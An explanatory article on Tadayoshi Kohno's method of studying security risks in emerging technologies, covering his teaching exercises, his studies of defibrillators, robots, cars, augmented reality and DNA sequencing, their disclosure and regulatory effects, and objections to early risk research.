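# Tadayoshi Kohno's Method of Studying Security Risks Before Technologies Mature

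## How Kohno chooses and tests an emerging technology

Tadayoshi Kohno is a computer security researcher who studies how people could attack or misuse new technologies. He worked at the University of Washington from 2006 to 2025 and now holds a chair in computer science at Georgetown University. He has studied voting machines, implanted heart devices, cars, augmented reality and DNA sequencing, among other subjects. Much of this work can be described as anticipatory security research (not his own phrase), which looks for a technology's security and privacy risks before attackers exploit them or its design becomes fixed.

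On his homepage, Kohno writes that he tries to envision the world "in 5, 10, or 15 years", anticipate the risks and harms that might arise, and then study them and explore remedies. On an older, undated page, he described the aim more combatively, as staying "one step ahead of the 'bad guys'" by picking out emerging technologies with significant risks and developing solutions before real threats appear. The newer wording is broader because it covers harms with no attacker behind them and allows for several possible futures.

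### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner or user does not want. In *Introduction (Continued)*, a lecture for his undergraduate security course, Kohno (2010) gave everyday examples, such as a privileged account that still has its default password.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do, and what needs protecting. Security researchers call the things to be protected assets, and Kohno's examples include laptops, source code, and a company's reputation. His list of possible adversaries includes national governments, terrorists, the system's own supplier, *The New York Times*, and the user's family and ex-friends.

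A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could get input into it. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes the points where an attacker could extract data, which matters for a device that transmits medical records by radio. Disclosure means telling makers, authorities, users or the public about a vulnerability.

Kohno taught his students to analyze a system in a fixed order. They summarize it, list its assets, identify adversaries and the threats they pose, look for vulnerabilities, and then estimate the risk. One version of the final step is a product:

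Risk = Asset × Threat × Vulnerability

Here the asset has a value in money, and the threat and the vulnerability are probabilities. Kohno warned that these numbers are difficult to assign, and offered a rough ranking, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", as an alternative. The numbers are hardest to assign for a new technology, because nobody has a record of past attacks to estimate from. An experiment can establish whether a vulnerability exists, but it provides much less evidence about whether anyone will want to exploit it.

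### Choosing a technology and planning the test

Kohno, in *Experimental Computer Security Research*, an undated lecture, laid out the method from the choice of a topic to dealings with the press. A technology is a good candidate, in his account, if it has these properties:

- It has high impact.
- Innovation in it is rapid and still going on.
- People interact with it in unusual ways, or it works under unknown or unusual constraints.
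- Researchers stand to learn something from the analysis.
- The security risks could be significant.
- Its security is outside the current focus of both security researchers and the people who develop the technology.

Kohno listed being early in a technology's life under a separate heading, "also desirable," because it allows security work to be proactive. A product that has been sold for years still qualifies if it meets the other conditions, and several of his best-known studies tested products that anyone could already buy.

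The defibrillator study described below began with a clearly neglected risk. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist who later led the work with Kohno, had tried to interest doctors in the security of heart implants. UW CSE's *NY Times* (2013), a post from Kohno's department at Washington, reproduces Fu's recollection that many of them hung up and thought him "crazy to worry about the security of a device in the chest". Neglect alone doesn't show that a risk is significant, since people also ignore small risks. Kohno's list presumably also includes potentially significant risks for this reason.

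After choosing a technology, the researchers decide how many artifacts to test. An artifact is a particular product or system that represents a wider class. Kohno recommends a deep study of one artifact when the technology is novel or the analysis is technically hard. He prefers a broad study of several when the main contribution is a new attack method or a synthesis across products. He and his colleagues studied a single defibrillator in depth and three toy robots more broadly. A deep study can prove that a product on sale has a flaw, but it doesn't show how many other products share it.

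Researchers test the technology through an experimental security analysis, in which they try to attack a real product under controlled conditions. As well as finding a way in, Kohno expects the experiment to help establish a threat model where none exists yet, including who the attackers are, what needs protecting, which strategies might work and how significant the risks are. It can expose problems specific to the field that ordinary good practice will not solve. It also gives researchers concrete findings to discuss with manufacturers and regulators, who know the constraints on any remedy. In the same lecture, Kohno said that building systems, measuring them and studying the people who use them are critical kinds of security research too.

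The work continues after publication. For medical devices, Kohno described two outcomes to avoid. The media could hype the results and alarm patients, or industry, the medical device community and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could ignore the results. A quiet release is less likely to alarm patients, but it also makes the findings easier to ignore.

### Imagining what could go wrong

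Researchers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of, and Kohno has developed several exercises to help people think of them. He designed the exercises mainly for teaching and based them on the security mindset, the habit of looking at any system and asking how someone could make it fail.

The security review is the oldest of these exercises. In a 2007 post on *How to think like a security professional*, the blog for his University of Washington course, Kohno asked students to imagine an advertisement for a new product called the Miracle Foo. Some readers will want to use the product, while others will wonder how somebody could subvert it, and he wanted his students to learn the second reaction. Under his 2010 instructions, a review covered the system, its assets, adversaries and threats, potential weaknesses, potential defenses, and risks. Students could speculate about weaknesses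 if they said so, which means a review yields hypotheses that still need to be tested by experiment.

Schneier (2008) described student reviews of smart pill boxes, traffic lights and a car dealership in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, an essay on Kohno's course. The student who reviewed the dealership had picked up her car after a service by giving only her last name, and she considered how a thief might do the same. The exercise was still in use at the University of Washington in spring 2025. In *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*, students name people who benefit and people who are harmed when a product works as intended before they consider attackers.

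Science fiction prototyping departs further from the existing product. Kohno and Johnson (2011), in *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, described how engineers write stories about a technology they are designing to see how it might fit into a future society, and then revise the design. Johnson worked on forecasting at Intel, and the two adapted the technique to Kohno's ten-week course for senior undergraduates. Groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology that interacted with people in non-trivial ways and that an attacker might want to compromise. One suggested example was a wireless glucose monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's readings over the Internet. The monitor raises questions that have little to do with code, such as what an over-controlling parent would do with it, or what would happen if the child wanted to hide the condition from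 friends.

The students planned their stories around a few questions, including what mass adoption would imply, what the worst possible failure would be, and how the technology would work in an average home. They wrote a five-part outline that introduced a near-future world, presented a surprise caused by the technology, followed its consequences, drew a lesson and explored where that lesson led. They also wrote a two- or three-page reflection on the security issues. Kohno and Johnson did not ask for finished prose because they thought students did most of their learning while planning.

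They presented the technique as a complement to threat modeling, which works only if a designer already suspects that a system needs security. Threat modeling might also favor tattooing a password on a patient with a wireless implant, because the patient could never lose it, without revealing that the tattoo could remind patients of the concentration camps of the Second World War.

There is little evidence that writing stories improves foresight. Kohno and Johnson relied on student feedback and their own subjective observations, with no comparison group, so the exercise does not show that students became better at predicting real attacks. Kohno and Johnson also acknowledged that an outline can explore only one or two issues in depth.

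*The Security Cards* covers threats broadly rather than in depth. Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013) offered the deck to teachers, researchers and professionals to help them brainstorm about threats. It has 42 cards in four suits: Human Impact, Adversary's Motivations, Adversary's Resources and Adversary's Methods. Each card has a theme, a photograph, questions and a few examples. In one suggested activity, groups of three to five people choose a system, rank the cards within each suit by relevance and risk, and then see whether particular attackers or attack scenarios emerge.

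A programmer might not think of some of the themes unprompted. The motives include "Desire or Obsession" and "Self-Promotion", and one of the resources is "A Future World". In a later poster abstract, Denning, Friedman and Kohno explained that three of the suits describe the adversary, while Human Impact broadens the view of what a compromised system might damage. That suit includes relationships, emotional wellbeing and the biosphere.

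### The defibrillator study of 2008

An implantable defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and can shock it back into rhythm. Clinicians use an external unit called a programmer to read its data and adjust its settings by radio, without surgery. Surgeons in the United States implanted more than 2.6 million pacemakers and ICDs between 1990 and 2002. Yet Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues knew of no rigorous public investigation of how a real commercial device behaved when they wrote *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008). Kohno led the work with Fu and William Maisel, a cardiologist who had hundreds of patients with such implants and had chaired an FDA advisory panel on circulatory devices.

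The team tested one ICD, a typical Medtronic model that had been on the US market since 2003. It easily met most of Kohno's criteria, but it was not new. The radios in implants were changing, however. Newer models were gaining longer-range links that let, for example, a home monitor collect data while the patient slept, and the team wanted to understand the risks before the devices became more complex. In a University of Washington news release, Kohno said electronic voting had shown the importance of understanding the risks of new technologies before they are "widely deployed". Because millions of people already had ICDs, that lesson could apply only to future generations of the device.

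The threat model had three classes of adversary. One had obtained a commercial programmer, and the team found no technical mechanism on the units it examined that would restrict them to authorized staff. Another was an eavesdropper who could record the radio traffic but not transmit. The third could also send signals of their own with a software radio, a general-purpose radio under a computer's control. The results differed by class:

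| What the adversary could do | With a commercial programmer | Eavesdropper | With a transmitting radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's identity, medical history and heart data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change settings or turn off therapies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Command a shock | Yes | No | Yes |

The researchers ran these tests on a laboratory bench, with invented patient data. The implantable defibrillator and its programmer did not encrypt what they sent, so the patient's name, date of birth, medical ID number and history were readable, as were the doctor's name and phone number. Turning off the therapies left the defibrillator unable to respond to dangerous heart rhythms. At least three of 30 attempts to trigger a shock succeeded, with a directly measured average peak of 137.7 volts, compared with 138.4 volts when the commercial programmer gave the same command. The evidence on battery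 life was weaker, because the team found signs that an outsider could keep the device transmitting but did not measure how much power this would use.

In the shock experiment, the programmer's software had safeguards to stop a doctor from accidentally commanding a shock while the implant's automatic therapies were off, but the implant carried out such a command when it came from another radio. A discussion on paper probably would not have shown that the safeguards were in the programmer and not in the implant. Halperin and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should not rely on external equipment to protect an implant, and that the implant itself should check that its therapies are on before it runs a test of them.

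The attacks worked at a range of several centimeters. The researchers did not try to extend that range and gave no upper bound. Kohno put it at about 10 centimeters in his lecture on the method. An attacker would have had to be almost touching the patient, which fits Kohno's judgment that the risk to patients at the time was small.

#### Three defenses that use no battery power

An ICD is hard to protect with ordinary security measures. Its battery must last for years, and replacing it may require another operation, so security computations use energy needed for heart therapy. Strict access controls could also keep an ambulance crew from reaching the device in an emergency. The team therefore built three prototype "zero-power" defenses, which draw their energy from the incoming radio signal.

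Zero-power notification sounds an alarm when someone communicates with the implant. The alarm makes secret access harder but doesn't block communication, so the implant stays accessible in an emergency. To imitate a human chest, the researchers put the prototype under a centimeter of bacon and on top of packed ground beef, and could still hear it from a meter away. They noted that a patient who was somewhere noisy or had poor hearing might not hear the alarm, and that the same part could vibrate instead.

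Zero-power authentication makes a programmer prove that it is genuine. All legitimate programmers hold a master key *K_M*, and each implant has an identity *I* and its own key, *K* = *f*(*K_M*, *I*), where *f* is a function whose output an outsider cannot predict. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The programmer asks for access.
2. The implant replies with *I* and a number *N*, which should be fresh and unpredictable each time.
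3. The programmer works out *K*, encrypts *N* with it and returns the result.
4. The implant does the same calculation and grants access only if the two answers match.

The prototype ran a simplified version, with a fixed *N* that the programmer knew in advance. The master key is a larger weakness, because hospitals, clinics and ambulances would all need to have it, and its theft would undo the protection. Halperin and colleagues left managing such keys as an open problem.

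The remaining defense is sensible key exchange, in which the implant sends a temporary key as sound and vibration. A microphone against the skin can pick up the key, and the patient can feel the transmission. The prototype sent a 128-bit key in 0.4 seconds. The measurements suggested that eavesdropping from a distance would be difficult, but Kohno and his coauthors called them preliminary. They did not build any of the defenses into a real ICD. They offered them as a foundation for other designers and did not claim that manufacturers should adopt them unchanged.

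#### Disclosure and the press

Halperin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no malicious attack that had ever harmed a patient with an implanted device. They deliberately left out details that would have turned the paper into a guide for attackers. Contrary to the custom of their field, they described no scenarios in which someone attacks a patient. They proposed a remedy or a technical direction for every vulnerability they reported.

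Kohno later recalled that the team saw three options for handling the press. It could do nothing, which might avoid hype but would leave others to shape the story and might not move industry or the FDA to act. It could promote the results loudly, which would get attention but frighten patients. The team chose the third option, which was to approach respected outlets before publication and undersell the story. The researchers stressed that the devices save lives, that the present risk was low, and that they were concerned about future versions. They prepared a list of questions and answers for the public and avoided words such as "hacker", "attacker", "adversary" and "malicious".

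They did not keep to this entirely. The paper uses "adversary" and "malicious" freely, as security papers do. In the university's news release, Kohno told patients not to be concerned, but he also spoke of a "malicious security attack" and called the research "a wake-up call for the industry".

The coverage was similarly mixed. IEEE's *News Bits* (2008), a digest of security news, recorded a *New York Times* story of March 12, two months before the team presented the paper. The story's headline included "Hacker Attacks", while the digest's summary began by calling the threat "largely theoretical". *Scientific American* reported the researchers' assurance that patients were in no imminent danger. The reassurance reached readers, but this does not show what the coverage would have been without the early approach. Kohno treated the press as only one part of the follow-through and urged researchers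 to keep talking to industry and government after the stories ran.

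## Robots, cars, headsets and DNA: how early the studies came and what followed

The defibrillator study came before any known attack had harmed a patient, but long after surgeons had begun implanting the devices in large numbers. Whether it was early depends on what the word means. A study can come before many people own a product, before the product becomes more connected and complex, or before attackers take an interest in it. Kohno's best-known studies compare as follows:

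| Study | Before many people owned it? | Before it became more connected and complex? | Before known attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator, 2008 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Toy robots, 2009 | Partly for the toys, yes for the household robots they represented | Yes | Yes |
| Cars, 2010 and 2011 | No | Partly, as cars already had cellular links | Yes |
| Augmented reality, from 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
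| DNA sequencing, 2017 | No for research, yes for newer uses such as data storage | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the hardest to verify because researchers know only about attacks that somebody noticed and reported. A "yes" means that they knew of none.

### Toy robots as stand-ins

The household robots that worried Kohno's group in 2009, such as machines to lift elderly people or keep children company, were mostly still in the future, so the group tested toys and gadgets instead. For *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) chose three products with different mixes of the abilities they expected in later robots. The Rovio was a webcam on wheels for adults, the Spykee was a similar machine for children, and the RoboSapien V2 was a humanoid toy with gripping hands. The Rovio and the Spykee had gone on sale only in late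 2008.

In some configurations, an outsider who intercepted either camera robot's traffic could obtain the owner's login details, then drive the robot around the house while watching and listening through it. Anyone who could reach the Rovio over a network could get its video, even when the owner had set a password. Denning and her coauthors counted spying on a child in her bedroom among the most serious risks. The RoboSapien was less of a threat. It picked up a set of keys but couldn't light a match or open a door.

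The team also combined two robots, using the Rovio's camera to guide the RoboSapien's hands. This required an extra device to relay commands to the RoboSapien, and Kohno later described such an attack as "not easy today". But the demonstration revealed a problem that a manufacturer could miss by testing only its own robot.

The team based its case for future danger on an analogy with computers. In a 2009 talk, *The Future of Household Robots*, it compared a timeline of computers with a timeline of attacks on them, and observed that the attacks came later and then grew more frequent. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet attacked a household robot. The team rated the risks as mild to moderate at the time and more severe in the future. The analogy gives some reason to expect attacks eventually, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will happen.

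Kohno later questioned the timing, noting in his lecture on the method that the study was ["maybe too early"]. The team had presented the work at a conference for designers of household technology and had written advice for owners, but Kohno listed no effects on industry for it, while he listed several for the car studies. In 2024 ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported attacks in which strangers had taken over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. That was 15 years after the study, a long time for advice about particular products to stay useful.

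### Cars and the objection about physical access

Cars were an old technology, but manufacturers had filled them with networked computers and were connecting them to the outside world. Kohno's group worked with researchers at the University of California San Diego, and each team bought the same model of 2009 sedan. For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they connected their equipment to the car's internal network. They could make a parked car's dashboard show 140 miles per hour, and they could apply or disable the brakes regardless of what the driver did. They tested both brake attacks on the road.

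Critics replied that an attacker who could connect a device inside a car could just as easily cut its brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called this criticism "justifiable" in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), and designed their study to test whether an attacker could compromise a car without touching it.

The team sorted the possible routes into the car by how close the attacker had to get. Some attackers could go through an intermediary, such as a mechanic's diagnostic equipment or a music disc that the owner plays. Others could use a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth, or reach the car from any distance through its built-in cellular connection. The team tested at least one route of each kind and got complete control of the car's computer systems every time. In one demonstration, they sent a single command to two cars more than 1,000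 miles apart. For safety, it only made the cars' audio systems chime.

This answered the objection about access, but not the question of why anyone would attack a car. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside the laboratory and said there was no clear way to predict how serious the threat would become. They regarded terrorism and "cyber war" as highly speculative, so they looked at theft and surveillance instead. They showed that a thief could remotely unlock the car, start it and bypass its anti-theft system, so that an unskilled accomplice could get in and drive. In their test the accomplice drove only forward and backward, because they did not want to break the steering lock. They also recorded conversations in the cabin and tracked the car's location. Theft and surveillance are plausible motives, and the team had tested the capabilities behind them, but the tests do not establish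 how often criminals would choose this over an easier method.

The study covered only one model, although the manufacturer had made between 100,000 and 200,000 units of it that year. The researchers suspected that some attacks would work on related models but did not test this.

Their explanation of the flaws probably applies more widely. Almost all the vulnerabilities lay where code from one organization met code from another. Car companies bought finished electronic parts much as they bought mechanical ones, and often had no access to the software inside. A supplier could test its own part against a specification, but nobody was well placed to find mistakes in how the parts fitted together. Checkoway and colleagues proposed remedies such as refusing unsolicited connections and checking incoming data. They said none of these ideas were new, and thought the industry had neglected them partly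 because nobody had yet attacked its products.

### Augmented reality before the headsets

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images, sounds or sensations to a person's experience of the real world, for instance through a headset. Franziska Roesner, a University of Washington computer scientist who studied AR's security risks with Kohno, wrote in MIT Technology Review that their research program began in 2011, before Google announced its Glass headset.

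Roesner, Kohno and Molnar studied augmented reality (AR) so early that there was little to attack. In *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems* (2014), they therefore mapped possible risks without testing a product. They divided AR systems by scale, from one application, to several applications on one device, to several people's devices working together. At each scale, they looked at what the system displays, what it takes in and who can access its data.

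Some of the problems were familiar from smartphones, such as an application that leaks its user's location. Others came from the way AR changes what people perceive. A malicious application could place a false speed limit over a real road sign, or hurt someone with flashing lights and loud noise. The paper proposed that users always have a reliable way to turn off every output and return to the real world. For the time being, they could take off a headset, but that would not work for a display built into a windshield or, one day, an implant.

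Applications can also conflict when each is working properly. If five of them label the same object, the system must decide which labels the user sees. Two people in the same room may see different things, and one could reveal a secret by assuming the other sees it too. A device that records all the time also affects bystanders who never agreed to use it.

Roesner and colleagues wanted designers to deal with these issues while the technologies were "young and malleable". A few years later, in *Who Is Thinking About Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality* (2017), Roesner still urged action before designs were "set in stone". The map consisted of reasoned predictions and could not show which of them would matter in use.

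Researchers could run experiments once there were headsets to test. In *Towards Security and Privacy for Multi-User Augmented Reality* (2018), Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues studied people using Microsoft's HoloLens and interviewed them about their concerns. According to the abstract, participants readily treated virtual objects as real despite the headset's limitations, and some stepped around them for fear of tripping. This supports the earlier concern about deceptive images, but it does not show that anyone had used such images to cause harm. Participants also wanted control over who could place or change virtual objects in a shared space. In 2019, Kohno, Roesner and a colleague published a system for sharing AR content securely among several users.

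### Taking over a computer with DNA

Laboratories were already sequencing DNA routinely in 2017, but the technology was still moving into forensics and data storage. The cost of sequencing a human genome at the company Illumina had fallen from about $100,000 in 2009 to $1,000 in 2014. In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017) saw little or no sign that attackers were interested in the field. They wanted to understand its weaknesses "before mass adoption".

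A sequencer reads a DNA sample and turns it into a computer file, which other programs then process. To test whether the sample itself could carry an attack, the team encoded malicious instructions in a DNA sequence, ordered the strand from a commercial supplier at a retail price of $89, and sequenced it. When a program processed the resulting file, the researchers gained remote control of the computer.

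The team had deliberately weakened the target by inserting a known vulnerability into a real program for compressing DNA data and turning off common security protections on the computer. They described the result as close to the "best possible" environment for an attacker. Even so, sequencing errors and the random order of the data made the attack unreliable. The team estimated that it would work on any one file 37.4% of the time, and it worked on one of their four files. The experiment proved that DNA can carry a working attack through the sequencing process, but not that a real laboratory was vulnerable.

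Ney and colleagues reviewed 13 widely used DNA analysis programs for evidence about real laboratories. These programs used risky programming functions much more often than programs that attackers regularly target, such as web servers. The team also found three flaws that could make programs crash when given more data than they had set aside memory for. Attackers can often turn such a crash into a takeover, but the researchers did not try. The review is better evidence of weaknesses in existing software than the DNA attack is, although it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit those three flaws using DNA.

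Ney and colleagues came across another risk by accident. Laboratories often sequence samples from different customers together, and a little data can end up in the wrong customer's file. Biologists knew this caused errors, but Ney and colleagues considered whether it could also leak secrets. They found about 0.007% of another research group's data in their own results. Even a few stray sequences could reveal which species a competitor was studying.

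Yaniv Erlich, a geneticist at Columbia University, liked the attack's creativity but called it "unrealistic" in Nextgov's *These Scientists Took Over a Computer by Encoding Malware in DNA* (2017). According to the article, the malicious DNA would cause a glitch that most sequencing centers would notice and fix. Erlich agreed that the field had "relatively relaxed security standards", and passed on a rumor that criminals had got into one large institution's sequencing machines because it had kept the default passwords. In *Researchers Hijack a Computer Using DNA Malware*, a report for *The Scientist*, Offord also pointed out that the team had weakened the system. Kohno told Nextgov that "the present-day threat is very small".

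### What manufacturers and regulators did about cars

The car was a Chevrolet Impala. The researchers told the government and the car's manufacturer, General Motors, about their findings early, and did not name the company in their papers. Checkoway and colleagues were too hopeful when they wrote in 2011 that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed". In 2015 Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that General Motors had taken nearly five years to protect its vehicles fully from the attack.

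Fiat Chrysler responded faster to a more public demonstration. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the Internet while Greenberg was driving it on a highway. Within days of his article, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The comparison isn't entirely fair to General Motors, because Miller and Valasek had been in contact with Fiat Chrysler for months and the industry had four more years to prepare. Still, it suggests that quiet disclosure alone can leave a serious flaw in place for a long time.

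The university studies clearly influenced these researchers. In a 2013 report on car networks, Miller and Valasek cited the earlier work and set out to publish technical details that it had withheld. The influence on funders and regulators is harder to establish. Kohno has listed several effects of the car studies:

- SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, set up a task force on automotive computer security.
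- DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, invested $60 million in vehicle security.
- The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, developed a laboratory for cybersecurity testing.
- The car industry hired significant numbers of security specialists.

He has since said that DARPA spent $70 million. The program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), began in 2012 and used mathematical proof to rule out certain kinds of software flaws. Its test vehicles included a small drone and an unmanned helicopter as well as cars, so neither figure measures spending on car security alone. Kohno notes that a *60 Minutes* television report on the program showed the car his team had used. This is evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show how much the studies influenced DARPA's decision.

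Binding rules came a decade after the experiments. UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The European Union applied it to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles two years later. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization published a matching engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, in 2021. In the United States, NHTSA has issued voluntary guidance.

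Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to show how they manage risks from their suppliers, where Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the problems. This match is weak evidence that the 2011 study shaped the rule, because by then regulators could also draw on the Jeep recall and ten years of other research.

### Medical devices after 2008

Official records show a clearer link for medical devices. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that researchers had demonstrated attacks on defibrillators and insulin pumps. It recommended that the FDA pay more attention to information security when reviewing such devices. The FDA issued its first full guidance on cybersecurity for new devices in 2014.

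The FDA's guidance was not legally binding, but in December 2022 Congress made cybersecurity a legal requirement for some medical devices through section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers new applications, from March 2023 onward, to sell devices that contain software and can connect to the Internet. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The FDA revised its guidance in June 2025 to explain these duties. Many older devices remain in use without having met the requirements, because their applications were submitted before March 2023.

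Kohno credits the defibrillator study with helping to start the field of medical device security and with significant changes in industry and government. The 2012 audit supports part of that claim. But the law came 14 years after the study, and by then other researchers had found flaws in insulin pumps and ransomware had disrupted hospitals.

The 2008 study had less effect on the newer implants with longer-range radios, which it was meant to protect. In March 2019, US authorities warned that the radio system in many such defibrillators from Medtronic, which also made the one tested in 2008, had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands. Engineers had time to act on the study, but a very similar weakness still reached patients.

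### Later work on headsets and DNA

The evidence of outside influence is thinner for augmented reality (AR). In *CAREER Towards Secure Augmented Reality Platforms*, Roesner reported contact with Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Niantic through meetings, presentations and student placements. Such contact gives researchers a chance to affect a design, but it doesn't show that any company changed one. Kohno's understanding is that later work on manipulating what AR users perceive helped motivate DARPA's Intrinsic Cognitive Security program, which aims to protect users from such attacks.

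Much of the follow-up on DNA came from Kohno and his collaborators. His publications include a 2020 study of security risks in online genealogy services and a 2022 paper on altering the results of consumer genetic tests by adding DNA to the sample. In April 2023, US authorities warned of a serious flaw that could let an attacker take control of several Illumina sequencing machines over a network, without using any DNA.

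## The case for studying risks early, and the objections

Kohno has made his case for early study piecemeal, in lectures, interviews and a short magazine essay. The four premises below are a reconstruction of that case, not a list of his own:

1. Researchers can identify some of a technology's risks while it is immature.
2. Designers can change a technology more easily at that stage.
3. A tested attack on a real artifact teaches and persuades people more than speculation does.
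4. Publishing the results before attackers act does more good than harm.

Parts of this argument are close to Kohno's own wording. In his lecture on the method, he said his group wanted to "anticipate risks with future technologies" and "address those risks early". He also said that testing real artifacts gives an "informed understanding of the risks" and raises awareness among consumers, designers and policy makers. The premise about publication is more of an inference, based on his worry that staying silent might not move industry or regulators to act, and on his own practice of publishing.

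Most of the objections are general and come from writers who were not discussing Kohno. Critics raised two about his own studies: that the first car attacks needed physical access, and that the DNA attack was unrealistic. In both cases, they doubted whether an attack that works in a laboratory would ever happen outside it.

### Whether anyone can foresee the risks

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that people can still control a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the automobile in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution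 or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Later the harm was obvious, but so many other things depended on cars that change was difficult.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, and advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, in which they can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little expense. Croy replied that following this advice still requires prediction, because making decisions easier to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He thought predictions could be more or less reliable. In 1990, for instance, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of cars.

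Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that Collingridge's own work allows for some foresight. Knowing about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake, even before people have experience with the technology.

Computer security fits this reply well. A researcher can test a single defibrillator to see whether it checks who is sending it commands, because that depends on its design, whereas the pollution from cars depended on how many people would buy them and how far they would drive. Engineers also had many similar cases to draw on, since they had already seen attackers exploit unencrypted messages and unchecked input on ordinary computers. But such experience is less helpful for predicting how people will use a technology or who will want to attack it. Collingridge's objection therefore applies more strongly to Kohno's newer,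 broader aim of anticipating harms that involve no attacker than to his experiments.

In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) criticized a habit of argument he saw in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with a technology that might exist one day (the "if") and moves on to a consequence that needs attention now (the "then"), which makes an improbable future look inevitable. Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people waste it on incredible futures while real technologies are changing the world.

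One of Nordmann's examples was the fear that machines connected to the brain would invade privacy by reading minds. A few months later, in *Protecting Security and Privacy* (2007), an MIT Technology Review essay for a general audience, Kohno asked whether a gaming helmet with brain sensors could "reveal your private thoughts" to malicious software. Nordmann's criticism applies to that question, although he was not writing about Kohno.

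The evidence for mind reading was weak. Paralyzed patients who spelled out words with brain implants had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to about 40 a few years later. The draft minutes of one workshop included a projection that, at a similar rate of progress, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that faster spelling is not a step toward reading thoughts, because a thought has meaning and nobody has shown that it exists as a physical object in one person's brain. He also quoted a more careful version of the worry from James Moor and John Weckert, who thought that reading thoughts might be difficult but that detecting signs of anger or sexual arousal "might be rather easy". A helmet that leaked those signs would be a serious privacy risk even if it couldn't read thoughts.

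Nordmann's own advice supports part of Kohno's method. He wrote that the first practical step should be to find out "precisely what new capabilities" people might face. An experimental security analysis does this for one product. His criticism therefore largely does not apply to the defibrillator and car experiments, but it does apply to the student stories and the early map of augmented reality risks, which had little or nothing to test. His point about scarce attention applies even to good experiments. The 2009 study of household robots, which Kohno later thought might have come too early, took time that could have been spent on products already in wide use.

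### Whether early warnings change designs

Collingridge's dilemma supports the premise that young technologies are easier to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political reason. By the time a technology's risks are clear, some groups have a stake in its continued use and will resist control.

Even when a change is easy, a manufacturer may not make it before the first attack, because it has no losses to justify the expense. Kohno said in University of Washington Magazine's *Professor works to keep a step ahead of hackers* that people weren't thinking about security because they "haven't been burned in the past". According to the article, some people inside companies shared his concerns, but their employers had not acted. Kohno hoped customers would pressure companies to act, and wanted *Consumer Reports* to start analyzing product security.

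Croy's point about cost also applies here. A designer who guards against an attack that never comes has wasted money, and in an implant the precaution may also drain the battery. This objection is weakest where the precaution requires little money or power, as when an implant checks that its therapies are on before it runs a shock test. It is also weak where later repair is very expensive, as when replacing a device requires surgery.

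For the cases in between, designers can apply Collingridge's advice by building in a secure way to update the software. That way they don't have to predict every future attack correctly. The update system itself needs protection, because it gives attackers another way in.

The record only partly supports this premise. General Motors' long delay shows how slow late repairs can be, but the weakness in Medtronic's later defibrillators shows that designers may not act on early warnings.

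### Whether a feasible attack is a likely one

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most Internet users appear to get through each year unharmed. Security researchers often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest point, since an attacker will look for that point and use it. If nothing else mattered, far more people would be victims of online crime.

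Their answer was that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average. In symbols, if each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and gains *g* when it succeeds, the attack pays only if:

*p* × *g* > *c*

They gave the example of guessing that a bank password is the name of the customer's dog. Suppose this works for one account in 10,000, and that account yields $1,000. The average target is then worth 10 cents, so an attacker who spends more than that on learning each dog's name will lose money, even though the attack sometimes works.

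*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many victims it has. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so the attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average and a way to identify them.

Under this distinction, Kohno's defibrillator attack was targeted, because the attacker had to get close to each patient, which an ordinary thief would not bother to do. The first car attack was unattractive in the same way because it required physical access. The later car attack worked remotely, which removed much of the effort per victim and made it closer to a scalable attack, but the attacker still needed a way to profit.

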